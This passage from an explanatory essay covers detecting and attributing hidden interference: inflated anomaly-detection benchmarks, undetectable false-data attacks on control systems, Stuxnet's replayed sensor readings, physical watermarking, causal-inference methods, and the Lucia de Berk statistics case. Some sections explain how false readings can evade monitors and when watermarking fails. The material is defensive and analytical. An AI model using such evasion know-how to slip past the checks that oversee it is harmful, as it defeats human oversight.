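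F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Two-phase Dual COPOD Method for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control System* (2023) lists F1 scores on SWaT for 12 detectors, ranging from 0.35 to 0.93, the highest being its own. But the 2021 survey gives 0.88 for principal component analysis, a much older and simpler method, which does well because many of the plant's sensors and controls are linearly related. High scores on SWaT may therefore not carry over to plants with more complicated behaviour.

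A practice called point adjustment also inflates some scores. If a detector flags even one reading during an attack, the scorer gives it credit for every reading in that attack. Suppose a record of 100,000 readings contains ten attacks of 1,000 readings each, and a detector flags 1 percent of all readings at random. Its precision is 10 percent, its recall is 1 percent and its F1 is 0.02. But it will almost certainly flag at least one reading in every attack, in which case point adjustment raises its recall to 100 percent, its precision to 92 percent and its F1 to 0.96, higher than any score in the 2023 list.

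*Position* (2024), a critique of anomaly-detection research, includes random predictions in its comparisons to expose this problem. It also recommends that researchers stop using SWaT as a benchmark because the data are flawed. Another problem is choosing the alarm threshold after seeing the attacks, which a real operator can't do. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) avoids point adjustment and separates results that use such thresholds from results for alarms calibrated on normal data.

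Even a fairly calculated score can mislead because attacks are so common in the test data. *PhaseNet++* (2026) uses no point adjustment and sets its threshold so that about 1 percent of normal periods exceed it. Its test set contains 546 attack periods and 2,080 normal ones. If a detector with that threshold caught 70 percent of attacks (an assumed figure), its precision on this test set would be about 95 percent. In a plant where only one period in 1,000 contained an attack, its precision would be about 7 percent.

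An operator who does not know when interference began may train the detector on readings that already contain it. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) studies this kind of contamination and notes that detector rankings can change substantially with the choice of metric and test procedure.

### False readings that fit the model

A residual test checks whether readings agree with the model, so it can miss false readings that also agree with it. Suppose a main pipe splits into two branches, and the meters show 100 litres a minute in the main pipe and 60 and 40 in the branches. If one meter goes wrong, the flows no longer add up. But any three readings that add up will pass, even if they are false.

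Power grid operators use similar checks to find bad measurements. *False data injection attacks against state estimation in electric power grids* (Liu, Ning and Reiter, 2009) showed that these checks can miss deliberately false readings. If the false readings match another possible state of the grid, the residual does not change.

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012) gives a general condition for systems with linear equations. Interference is undetectable, however long the record, if the plant could have produced exactly the same readings without it, perhaps from a different starting state.

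A static monitor compares only readings taken at the same moment, and Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that it cannot detect interference with the way the plant changes over time. A dynamic monitor also checks that each reading follows from earlier ones, which makes undetectable interference much harder to achieve. In the tank example, a level of 505 mm is normal on its own and suspicious only given the previous level and the flows.

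Pasqualetti and colleagues also show how to find many of the blind spots from a map of which parts of the plant affect which others. Operators can use this to decide where to add sensors. The new sensors have to be independent, because another level sensor on the same compromised network may be as easy to falsify as the first. In a companion paper, Pasqualetti and colleagues design monitors that detect every detectable attack, but prove that working out which components are responsible is computationally hard.

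### Stuxnet

The best-known case of false sensor readings is Stuxnet, malicious software that targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to Langner's *To kill a centrifuge*, an early version recorded 21 seconds of normal readings, then replayed them in a loop to both the control-room screens and the alarm software while it interfered with the centrifuges. A check for abnormal values would have missed the loop, but a check for repetition might have exposed it, since real sensor noise rarely repeats exactly.

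Stuxnet could not hide broken centrifuges from the people who replaced them, but frequent breakdowns were normal at Natanz. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* cites officials who put the ordinary failure rate at up to 10 percent a year. One controller that Stuxnet targeted could serve 984 centrifuges, so up to about 98 of them might have failed in a normal year. If failures were independent, ten extra failures would have been only about one standard deviation above that.

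Zetter's *Countdown to Zero Day* reports that by January 2010 international inspectors were seeing centrifuges fail at an unprecedented rate, but that neither they nor, apparently, the Iranian technicians knew why.

The discovery came five months later and began with faulty computers, not sensor readings. In *The Man Who Found Stuxnet*, an interview published by Kaspersky (2011), Sergey Ulasen recalls that a customer in Iran had reported Windows computers crashing and restarting. Ulasen, then at a small antivirus company in Belarus, at first suspected a bad configuration or a conflict between programs. But computers with a fresh copy of Windows had the same fault, and his team eventually found the malicious software. Another researcher then noticed its connection to Siemens industrial control systems.

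Langner thinks the stealthier early version of Stuxnet might have stayed hidden if its makers had not released a cruder one in 2009. He also warns that something other than Stuxnet could have caused the problems at Natanz that year. The code is strong evidence of what its makers intended, but it does not show how much of the damage they caused.

### A secret signal in the controls

Sinopoli's *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* compares replayed sensor readings to the recorded security video that intruders show to guards. A guard who suspects a recording could switch a light on and off at random moments and see whether the picture changes. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Sinopoli proposed a similar test for control systems, now called physical watermarking. *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems* (Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli, 2014) further develops countermeasures to false sensor readings.

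The operator adds a small random signal to the control commands and keeps its values secret. The model includes the signal in its predictions, so the residual stays as small as before when the readings are genuine. Recorded readings do not respond to the new signal, so the residual starts to move in the opposite direction to the signal. For example, if the signal should have raised the level by 0.5 mm, the recorded level will tend to be 0.5 mm below the prediction.

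Suppose the operator of the tank varies the inflow so that the level rises or falls by a random extra amount each minute, with a standard deviation of 0.5 mm. If someone replays readings from before the watermark began, each reading supplies on average

½ × (0.5 / 1)² = 0.125 nats

of evidence. Collecting 6.9 nats takes about 55 minutes. Without the watermark, a recording that fitted the plant's normal operation would supply none, however long the operator watched. Doubling the signal cuts the time to about 14 minutes, but it also makes the variance it adds to the level four times as large.

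Engineers therefore have to balance detection against performance. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) describes the usual approach, which is to limit the loss of performance and choose the signal that gives the best chance of detection within that limit. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) extends this kind of design to nonlinear plants. The operator can add the signal without redesigning the controller.

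A small intervention can thus reveal something that observation alone cannot. *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, by Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, makes the same case for active tests against adversaries who know the controlled system well. The idea could also work outside engineering. For example, an exchange could delay its price feed by random fractions of a second and see which accounts' orders shift with it. Unlike the earlier tests that moved a mouse's cheese, this would show what the accounts respond to but not what their orders are meant to achieve.

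How much it helps to add a test signal, or watermark, depends on what the adversary knows and can reach. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that a test signal adds nothing against an adversary who knows the plant completely and can interfere with all the necessary parts of it. In their linear model, some interference remains invisible whatever signal the operator adds. Watermarking is most useful against an adversary who can access the sensors but only replays recorded readings.

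### Tests of watermarking

Ahmed, Palleti and Mishra (2022), in *A Practical Physical Watermarking Approach to Detect Replay Attacks in a CPS*, tried the method on WADI, a scaled-down city water network in Singapore. In earlier experiments there, a CUSUM detector had completely missed a theft of water because replayed readings hid it. The researchers varied the valves feeding six tanks at random between 25 and 45 percent open. Using 250 readings at a time, they detected all the replays at five tanks and 71 percent at the sixth. With 10 readings, detection ranged from 53 to 88 percent. They report that false alarms were also lowest with 250 readings, but their results table lists only detected and missed attacks.

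The signal was not very small, because the flow meters did not register slight valve movements. Customers still received the right amount of water on average, but the frequent movements used more power and increased wear. The method doesn't suit valves that can only be fully open or fully closed.

Aftabi and colleagues reduce these drawbacks by training a program to adjust the watermark's strength, keeping it weak until the readings look suspicious. They compared different training goals on an emulator of a Siemens machine-tool controller. The table shows the loss of control performance relative to the balanced version.

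| Training goal | Loss of performance | Average readings until an alarm | Later readings that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save energy | 0.06 | 34 | 5% |
| Balance energy, performance and detection | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Detect replays | 99 | 0 | 99.8% |

The program trained only to detect replays caught them about one reading sooner than the balanced version, but lost 99 times as much performance. In a trial on a physical motor, the balanced version recognised a replay within five readings. This shows the method can work on real equipment, but one scenario is not enough to establish a detection rate.

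False alarms were a bigger problem in a more complex task. *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers* (Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated robot arm that used a camera to avoid a moving human arm. A neural network predicted how the camera's view should change after each command. The detector caught replayed video in 29 of 30 runs with the watermark, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds, and in none without it. But the watermark also led to false alarms in 6 of 30 normal runs, up from none.

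An alarm was therefore only about 5 times as likely in a run with a replay as in a run without one. If one run in 100 involved a replay, fewer than one alarm in 20 would be real. With so few runs, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 39 percent. The researchers then tested an automatic stop during replays. The robot came within 3 cm of the human arm in 20 of 30 runs without the stop, and in none with it. Frequent false stops may be acceptable when a person is within reach of the robot, but would be much harder to justify on an unattended production line.

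## Tracing an anomaly to a cause and a controller

When a water plant's readings stop matching its model, the operator still has to find out whether a leak, a faulty meter or a thief is responsible. Analysts of markets and online discussions also have to trace anomalies to their causes. The methods below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, and they differ mainly in what the analyst has to assume about what else was happening at the time.

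### Correlation and order in time

Two events that happen together may have nothing to do with each other, so analysts often check which came first. The usual tool is Granger causality. As Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, defines it, one series Granger-causes another if its past improves predictions of the other, given everything else in the record. A standard measure of strength is

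F = ln( error variance without the first series / error variance with it )

Elvira warns that the name is misleading because the test detects prediction, not causation. The test also assumes that the record includes every relevant influence. For example, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure. An analyst who measures only those two may find a link between them, even in a simplified model where neither affects the other.

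*Causality Networks* (2014) gives a formula for this problem, which we can adapt to a market. Suppose news has a random effect a in each minute. A fast trader reacts one minute later, and slower traders move the price a minute after that:

fast trader's purchases: X_t = a_(t−1) + b_t

price change: Y_t = a_(t−2) + c_t

Here b and c are unrelated random influences, and a, b and c each have a variance of 1. The error variance in predicting the price is 2 without the trader's record and 1.5 with it, so F is 0.29. The purchases predict the price, but banning the trader would not change the price.

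*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a hidden common cause can produce a one-way link only if it reaches the second series later than the first. It recommends discarding two-way links. Discarding them helps less in markets, where some traders nearly always get news before others. *VARX Granger Analysis* (2024) advises against treating the results as a causal map when the record covers only a small fraction of the variables.

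### Events and comparison groups

In an event study, the analyst uses an earlier period to learn how a share usually moves with the market, predicts its return on the day of the event, and attributes the difference between the actual and predicted returns to the event. If a share normally moves as much as the market, and it rises 5 percent on a day when the market rises 1 percent, the analyst attributes 4 percentage points to the event. This assumes that nothing else affected the share that day and that traders had not expected the event.

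A suspect's own trades are poor events to study because the suspect chose their timing. The Mt. Gox regression had this weakness. A date someone else chose is better, such as the day a regulator bars a trader from the market.

Difference-in-differences adds a comparison group. Suppose a regulator bars a trader suspected of pushing up closing prices. The table shows invented figures for the average price rise in the last ten minutes of trading.

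| | Before the ban | After the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the trader dealt in | 0.50% | 0.10% | −0.40 points |
| Similar shares | 0.20% | 0.15% | −0.05 points |

effect of the ban = (0.10 − 0.50) − (0.15 − 0.20) = −0.35 points

The calculation assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the ban. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so analysts usually check whether the groups moved in parallel before the ban. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) points out that earlier parallel movement is neither necessary nor sufficient for the assumption to hold. *What makes a study design quasi-experimental?* (2025) explains that the choice of scale also matters. If both groups would instead have changed by the same percentage, the trader's shares would have fallen to 0.375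 percent without the ban, and the effect would shrink to −0.275 points.

Wang, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs*, show how badly the assumption can fail. They compared 584 US counties in states that raised their minimum wage in 2007 with 1,377 counties in states that had not. Teenage employment fell by 2.8 percent in the first group relative to the second, but it had already fallen by 3.9 percent in 2006. Adjusting for differences such as region and poverty changed the 2007 figure to 3.7 percent and the 2006 figure to 3.8 percent. If whatever caused the 2006 gap continued for another year, it could explain the entire 2007 fall.

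A hidden factor distorts the estimate only if it is related both to which group a unit is in and to how that unit would have changed anyway. Wang and colleagues calculate how strong such a factor would have to be to overturn a result. For the barred trader, the regulator's timing is an obvious candidate, since regulators tend to act after extreme behaviour that might have faded on its own. The comparison shares must also be unaffected by the trader, unlike Bitstamp's prices in the Mt. Gox case.

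If no single comparison is close enough, the analyst can construct a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of several unaffected units, chosen because it tracked the affected unit before the event. The analyst then repeats the exercise for each unaffected unit as if the event had happened there. If the gap between the affected unit and its synthetic control is the largest of 20 such gaps, chance alone would produce that result about one time in 20. The method still assumes that, without the event, the weighted average would have kept tracking the affected unit. *Synthetic Parallel Trends* (2025) relaxes assumptions of this kind by limiting how much departures from parallel trends can change after the event.

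### Outages, suspensions and rule changes

A natural experiment is most convincing when its timing is unrelated to the behaviour under study. An outage at a hosting company often meets this condition. If a price falls in half of ordinary hours but in all eight hours when a suspect's servers are down, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 256. The outage must not affect other traders directly, so a failure of the exchange would be much less useful.

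Account suspensions are weaker evidence because platforms choose which accounts to suspend based on their behaviour. The controller may also open new accounts, so the suspended accounts could have been responsible even if nothing changes after the suspension. Rule changes have exact dates, but people usually learn of them in advance. A rule change also often applies to everyone, so it helps to compare people who had different reasons to care about it. For example, Chicago's school probation policy raised the estimated rate of cheating only where past results were poor.

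### Dividing an outlier among its causes

Sometimes the investigator has only one unusual event to explain. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, start from a causal graph, a diagram of which variables directly affect which. Each variable is a function of its direct causes and its own random noise, X_j = f_j(causes of X_j, N_j). The outlier's score is

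S = −ln P(an event at least this extreme)

This resembles Yudkowsky's measure of optimization power, with extremeness in place of preference and nats in place of bits.

An example in the earlier paper *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers* (Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2019) shows why the largest anomaly may not be the cause. We can recast it with a price movement that is the sum of two independent parts, a fund's purchases and everything else, each with a standard deviation of 1. One day the purchases are 2 and everything else is 1, so the price moves by 3. That is 2.1 standard deviations for the price, which makes it a slightly stronger outlier than the purchases.

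The method divides responsibility for the anomaly by replacing each actual value with random draws from its usual distribution and recalculating the probability of a movement this large.

| Values kept as they were | Probability of a movement of 3 or more |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1.7% |
| Everything else | 2.3% |
| Purchases | 15.9% |
| Both | 100% |

Restoring the purchases first raises the probability from 1.7 to 15.9 percent, a gain of 2.24 nats. Restoring them last raises it from 2.3 to 100 percent, a gain of 3.78 nats. The two gains average 3.01 nats out of a total score of 4.08, so the purchases account for 74 percent of the outlier. This average over every possible order is a Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a group's winnings among its members.

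Budhathoki and colleagues illustrate the method with an imaginary shopping website on which four connected services were slow for one customer. The method attributes 58 percent of the main service's outlier score to that service itself, 40 percent to the database, and 1 percent to each of the other two. They also applied it to four days of extreme flow below the point where three English rivers meet, and it traced the extremes almost entirely to high flows upstream. This was a fairly easy test, because the upstream flows simply add together.

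The method needs the correct graph and a good model of how each variable responds to its causes. In simulations, it ranked the true causes less accurately as the researchers deleted more of the graph's connections. An investigator would not know to include a hidden optimizer in the graph, so its influence would appear as unusual noise in whichever variable it affected. In the example, this noise would direct the investigator to the fund's orders but would not show whether the fund was acting for somebody else.

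Okati, Garrido Mejia and colleagues (2024), in *Root Cause Analysis of Outliers with Missing Structural Knowledge*, offer simpler methods for events with a single root cause. These methods work because weak outliers rarely cause much stronger ones. Given that one variable's score is at least c, the chance that another's is at least c + δ is at most e^(−δ), or 0.7 percent when δ is 5 nats. An investigator who knows the causal graph can therefore look for the variable whose score rises most above those of its direct causes. Without the graph, the investigator can shortlist the variables with the highest scores. Schkoda and Janzing, in *Root cause analysis of outliers in unknown cyclic graphs*, show that a shortlist is also possible when variables affect each other in loops, if the disturbance is strong enough. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (2026) uses the same principle to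 reject wrong graphs, sometimes from a single outlier.

Like general anomaly detectors, all of these methods miss steering that keeps every observation within its normal range.

### How far a platform can steer its users

A video platform is an optimizer with a known owner, but its influence on users is hard to measure. If it recommends cooking videos to people who already like them, those people might have watched them anyway. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) sets out conditions for estimating the platform's effect without an experiment. The first version of the paper (2023) called this effect the steerability of consumption.

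They treat the platform as a controller that adjusts its recommendations u to what users consume, x:

x_t = f(x_(t−1)) + g(u_(t−1)) + ξ_t

u_t = h(x_t) + r(u_(t−1))

The investigator wants to estimate g, the effect of recommendations on consumption. The term ξ stands for outside shocks, such as news or a new trend, and r reflects the platform's tendency to change its recommendations gradually.

We can use variation in users' own viewing to estimate the effect of recommendations without running an experiment. Suppose, with invented figures, that two users each watch five hours of cooking videos this week, but a television show had led one to watch nine hours last week. The platform still recommends 20 cooking videos to that user and only 12 to the other. If users like the first watch 0.8 hours more next week than users like the second, each extra recommendation adds about 0.1 hours.

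Cheng and colleagues prove that the method works if users experience shocks in two successive periods and the platform responds to them. With only one shock, a platform that follows a fixed rule might make the same recommendation to everyone with the same current consumption, leaving nothing to compare. They also assume that last week's viewing affects next week's only through this week's viewing and recommendations. If the television show had given the first user a lasting taste for cooking videos, the method would attribute the show's effect to the platform.

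In a simulated recommendation system, researchers estimated that one user would give an average rating of 4.74 if the platform recommended a certain topic, close to the true value of 4.76. The estimate was less accurate for a version of the system that did not update itself. The researchers also treated avocado prices as a controller's actions and estimated that high prices cut US sales by about 15 percent, but nobody knows the true figure. Neither test used a real platform, where an auditor would need records of both what each user was shown and what they watched.

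### Ranking those who game a rule

Regulators often face many optimizers that pursue the same reward, and they have to decide which to audit first. The US government pays health insurers more for enrollees with certain diagnoses, and some insurers report diagnoses that are not justified. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, assume that each insurer p reports the diagnosis rate d that maximizes

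R(d) − λ_p · c(d − d*_p)

R is the payment, d*_p is the true rate among the insurer's customers, c is the cost of exaggerating, and λ_p measures how reluctant the insurer is to do it.

Nobody observes the true rate, so an analyst cannot determine λ_p from the data. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an insurer with a true rate of 5 percent reports 10 percent, while another with a true rate of 12 percent reports about 14 percent. The second reports more illness but exaggerates less. Chang and colleagues prove that an analyst can still rank the insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients.

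The proof assumes that all insurers face the same payments and costs, that every insurer could have patients of every type, and that the records include every patient characteristic that affects both the choice of insurer and the diagnosis. It also assumes that any remaining difference is gaming, which is a strong assumption because thorough doctors also find more illness.

In simulations with 20 agents whose populations differed greatly, seven audits guided by the best causal method caught 86 percent of the five worst offenders on average. A nearest-neighbour anomaly detector caught 52 percent. When the populations were alike, the anomaly detector did at least as well as the causal method.

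The evidence from real medical billing is much weaker. Chang and colleagues lacked data on private insurers, so they used the records of 37,893 Medicare patients. They treated each state as one agent, ranked the states by diabetes diagnoses, and compared the ranking with 104 statistics on health care in each state. The strongest positive correlation was 0.29, with the share of outpatient therapy providers run for profit (p = 0.036). But if none of the 104 statistics were related to the ranking, about four would show a correlation that strong by chance. Four of the five statistics with the strongest positive correlations concerned for-profit providers, as the researchers expected, though such statistics probably overlap. The method would also rank some state first even if no state were gaming the rule.

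### Fingerprints in climate science

Climate scientists attribute warming to particular causes without experimenting on the planet. They use physical models to calculate the pattern, or fingerprint, that each cause should produce, and then find the mixture that best fits the observations:

observed change = β₁ × greenhouse pattern + β₂ × solar pattern + natural variability

The physicist Klaus Hasselmann developed the statistical basis in 1979. If the plausible range for β₁ excludes 0, the greenhouse pattern is present. If the range also includes 1, the pattern's strength is consistent with the models' predictions.

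In 1967 Syukuro Manabe and Richard Wetherald calculated that more carbon dioxide would warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it. A brighter sun would warm both. Suppose the greenhouse pattern is +1 degree below and −2 above, the solar pattern is +1 and +0.5, and scientists observe +1 and −1.7 (invented figures). The best fit is β₁ = 0.88 for the greenhouse pattern and β₂ = 0.12 for the solar pattern. Scientists could not have separated the two causes by measuring only the lower atmosphere, because both produce +1 degree there.

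The approach works because researchers can derive the expected patterns from physics, independently of the observations. The models can also simulate a world without the extra gases, which provides a baseline that market analysts lack, although the result depends on how well the models reproduce natural variability. A market manipulator, unlike carbon dioxide, can also change behaviour to avoid detection. The closest human equivalent to these physical patterns is a rule that dictates an exact pattern, such as the Nasdaq dealers' convention of avoiding odd-eighth quotes.

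### From a cause to a controller

Data about effects seldom identify a controller. A price responds to an anonymous order in the same way whoever placed it, so price records can't distinguish between two suspects who would have placed the same orders. Investigators therefore need evidence of how someone did the steering. In the Mt. Gox, Nasdaq and Coscia cases, this came from account logs, recorded calls and testimony.

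Accounts that use the same device or payment card probably share a controller. A shared internet address is weaker evidence, because thousands of unconnected people may use the same privacy service. If 40 supposedly unrelated accounts go silent whenever one small server fails, they probably all depend on it, but they may still have different controllers if the server's owner rents it to several customers.

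Money flows can link accounts that share no equipment, as bitcoin wallet clustering did in the Tether study. Profits alone are weak evidence, since everyone who owned bitcoin gained when its price rose. Payments for an operation's servers or accounts are stronger evidence, because few outsiders would have a reason to make them.

Working hours can suggest where the people behind an operation live. In 2014 the security company FireEye reported that a hacking group it called APT28 had built 96 percent of its malicious programs on weekdays, and 89 percent between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. in the time zone that Moscow then used. If the group had built them at random times, the figures would have been about 71 and 42 percent. But other places share that time zone, and an operator can alter the recorded times. An automated system that runs all day leaves no such pattern, except perhaps when people repair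 it.

Reused code, images or passwords can connect a new operation to an old one if they are not publicly available, but they are also easy to plant. In February 2018, malicious software disrupted computers at the Winter Olympics in South Korea. One part of the program, a record of the tools used to build it, matched software from a North Korean group. Researchers at Kaspersky found that this record did not fit the rest of the code and concluded that someone had forged it. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

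The possibility of forgery greatly reduces the value of a clue. Suppose a distinctive piece of code appears in half of one group's attacks and in one in 1,000 attacks by others. Finding the code favours that group as the attacker by 500 to 1. If others also plant it in 5 percent of their attacks, the ratio falls to about 10 to 1. More clues of this kind may add little, because whoever planted one could have planted them all. Evidence that would have been hard to fake, such as a bank's payment records from before the operation began, deserves more weight.

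## Deciding what an alarm is worth

Tracing an alarm to a controller takes time and can end in an accusation. An investigator first needs to know how likely the alarm is to be real and how strong the evidence should be before anyone acts on it.

### From an alarm to a probability

The index-options autoencoder flagged every day on the Indian regulator's list and 15.6 percent of the other days. If those other days were innocent, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 6.4. The table shows how the chance that such an alarm is real changes with the base rate.

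| Days with manipulation | Odds before the alarm | Odds after the alarm | Chance that the alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 in 209 | 10 to 199 | 10 to 31 | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 1 to 99 | 6.4 to 99 | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 to 999 | 6.4 to 999 | 0.64%, or 1 in 157 |

In the last row, the detector would raise about 157 alarms in 1,000 days, of which 156 would be false. Better recall can't help, because the detector already finds every real case. For half of its alarms to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1 percent.

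*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that searches computer logs for intruders. A small network might produce a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. Even if the software catches every intrusion, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 means only two thirds of its alarms are real. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 percent of them are real. Recall matters much less. Lowering it from 100 to 70 percent at the lower false-alarm rate only reduces the share of real alarms from 67 to 58 percent.

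People also stop responding to a detector that often raises false alarms. Axelsson cites studies of power stations, mills and ships which suggest that most operators stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms are false. No such experiments had been done on intrusion detection at the time.

### Searching until something turns up

The number of chance alarms grows with the number of tests. An analyst who tries 20 patterns in 50 markets each month for 12 months runs 12,000 tests, and anyone who sees only the most striking result will badly overestimate its importance.

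*Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Statistical Society, gives a simple example. If 1,000 events fall at random over a year, the chance of eight or more on one particular day is below 1 percent, but the chance that this happens on at least one day of the year is about 93 percent. Health regulators routinely face this problem because they monitor many data series on large numbers of hospital trusts, as *Statistical Methods for Healthcare Regulation* (2011) describes.

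The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. A less strict method, which the statisticians Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed in 1995, controls the false-discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false:

1. For each test, calculate the p-value, which is the chance of a result at least this extreme under the baseline.
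2. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable share of false alarms, q.
4. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is no more than q × k / (number of tests).
5. Flag every case from rank 1 to rank k.

Both corrections reduce recall. The detector described earlier screened 10,000 stocks, 100 of them manipulated. If its scores follow normal curves, the results would be roughly as follows.

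| Rule | Manipulated stocks flagged | Innocent stocks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false-alarm rate for each stock | 90 of 100 | 495 of 9,900 |
| False-discovery rate of 10% | 32 of 100 | 4 of 9,900 |
| Bonferroni, 5% chance of any false alarm | 7 of 100 | usually none |

Another option is to search one part of the record for a pattern and test it on the rest. The analyst can then search freely, but has less data for the test. If a test on the full record has 90 percent recall, testing on half the record cuts recall to about 66 percent at the same false-alarm rate. Choosing the test before seeing any data avoids this loss, but the analyst will miss schemes that nobody thought of.

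These methods protect only against false alarms caused by chance. They can't correct for a wrong baseline, such as Benford's law applied to vote counts that cover too narrow a range.

### The case of Lucia de Berk

In 2001 a baby died suddenly at the Juliana Children's Hospital in The Hague. Staff had been gossiping about a nurse, Lucia de Berk, and the hospital soon listed other deaths and resuscitations during her shifts as suspicious. Investigators then collected records from two wards of the Red Cross Hospital, where she had worked earlier.

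| | Children's hospital | Red Cross, ward 41 | Red Cross, ward 42 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All shifts | 1,029 | 366 | 339 |
| De Berk's shifts | 142 | 1 | 58 |
| All incidents | 8 | 5 | 14 |
| Incidents in de Berk's shifts | 8 | 1 | 5 |

Henk Elffers, a law psychologist who advised the court on statistics, assumed that incidents were equally likely in every shift and independent of one another. We can reproduce the calculation from the table:

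1. The chance that all eight incidents at the children's hospital would fall in de Berk's shifts is about 1 in 9 million.
2. Any of the ward's 27 nurses might have had such a record, so Elffers multiplied by 27, which gives 1 in 335,000.
3. The chance of at least as many incidents as de Berk had is 1 in 73 on ward 41 and 1 in 14 on ward 42.
4. Multiplying the three results gives 1 in 342 million.

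The last step, multiplying the p-values, is a mistake. A p-value of one half is ordinary, but a nurse who had one on each of 20 wards would get a product of about 1 in a million. Meester, Collins and colleagues make this argument with 100 wards in *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case against the nurse* (2008). They also object that the factor of 27 is arbitrary, because Elffers could have counted every nurse in the hospital or the country. With 100,000 nurses (an invented figure), the result for the children's hospital would be about 1 in 90.

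Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, accounts for how many are being combined. Applied to Elffers's three results, it gives about 1 in 1.6 million. *Statistical Issues in Serial Killer Nurse Cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) gives the figure as 1 in 1,000, but the three results do not support that.

The assumption that all nurses are alike makes a bigger difference. Nurses decide when to call a doctor, which is how an event becomes an incident, and some may call sooner than others. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, therefore let the rate of incidents vary from nurse to nurse. Their formula for the chance of k or more incidents is

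P = ( m / (1 + m) )^k

where m is the number an average nurse would experience in the same number of shifts. De Berk had 14 incidents in 201 shifts, and m is 3.13, so P is 1 in 49. But the model assumes large differences, with a standard deviation equal to the average rate. If it were half the average, P would be about 1 in 700. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong call for research into how much nurses really differ.

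Meester and colleagues instead set aside the data from the children's hospital, which had raised the suspicion, and tested only the Red Cross data. They also corrected the number of shifts de Berk had worked on ward 41 from one to three.

| Calculation | Chance of a record at least this extreme |
|---|---|
| Elffers's product | 1 in 342 million |
| All wards pooled, identical nurses | 1 in 3.8 million |
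| Elffers's three results, Fisher's method | 1 in 1.6 million |
| All wards pooled, nurses differ | 1 in 49 |
| Red Cross only, wards treated separately | 1 in 45 |

Better formulas could not fix the flawed data. According to Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, people who already believed they had found a serial killer hurriedly compiled the children's hospital's records. They left out many incidents that did not seem "unexplained". One event was no longer counted as an incident after it turned out to have happened during de Berk's vacation. Several medical experts classified events as suspicious because de Berk had been there. The ward had had even more incidents two years earlier, when it had a different name, but the hospital's director had not told the investigators.

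Small biases of this kind can have large effects. In an example from Green and colleagues, deaths at a hospital rise from 100 to 200 a year when a new nurse arrives, for reasons unrelated to the nurse. If investigators call 10 percent of deaths suspicious both before and after the arrival, the number of suspicious deaths doubles, from 10 to 20. If they call 5 percent suspicious before and 15 percent after, the number rises sixfold, from 5 to 30.

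The figure of 1 in 342 million was meant to be the chance of such a record if only coincidence was at work, but it was also easy to misread as the chance that de Berk was innocent. Confusing the two is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, and Meester says the appeal judges committed it while questioning the defence's experts. Very few nurses murder patients, and Green and colleagues put the prior odds of guilt at around one in millions for any medical professional. At those odds, even a likelihood ratio of a million could leave coincidence the more likely explanation.

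In 2003 a court convicted de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders and sentenced her to life in prison. In 2004 the appeal court raised the number of murder convictions to seven. It said that statistical calculations had played no part in its verdict. It relied on toxicological evidence that she had poisoned one child, and once it had accepted this evidence, it required less for the other deaths.

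Metta de Noo, a doctor related by marriage to the hospital's chief paediatrician, came to doubt the medical evidence. She and her brother Ton Derksen, a philosopher of science, campaigned for a review, and the Supreme Court reopened the case in 2008. New analysis undermined the poisoning claim. The prosecution itself asked for an acquittal in March 2010, according to DutchNews' *Nurse Lucia de B not guilty says prosecution* (2010). The following month the court acquitted Lucia de B, who had spent six years in prison. It found no evidence of a crime in any of the ten cases, according to RNZ's *Dutch nurse acquitted of killings* (2010).

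### The Royal Statistical Society's guidance

Green and colleagues advise investigators to treat a cluster of deaths as a reason to look for other evidence. Harold Shipman, an English doctor convicted in 2000 of murdering 15 patients, first attracted attention because so many of his patients died. An initial police investigation found too little evidence to charge him, but police later discovered altered wills, falsified medical records and lethal doses of sedatives. If a careful search finds no such evidence where it should exist, that counts in the suspect's favour.

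They also recommend that:

- independent panels with all the relevant expertise guide the investigation, because hospital managers may be responsible for other possible causes;
- experts such as toxicologists know nothing about the case that they don't need for their own task;
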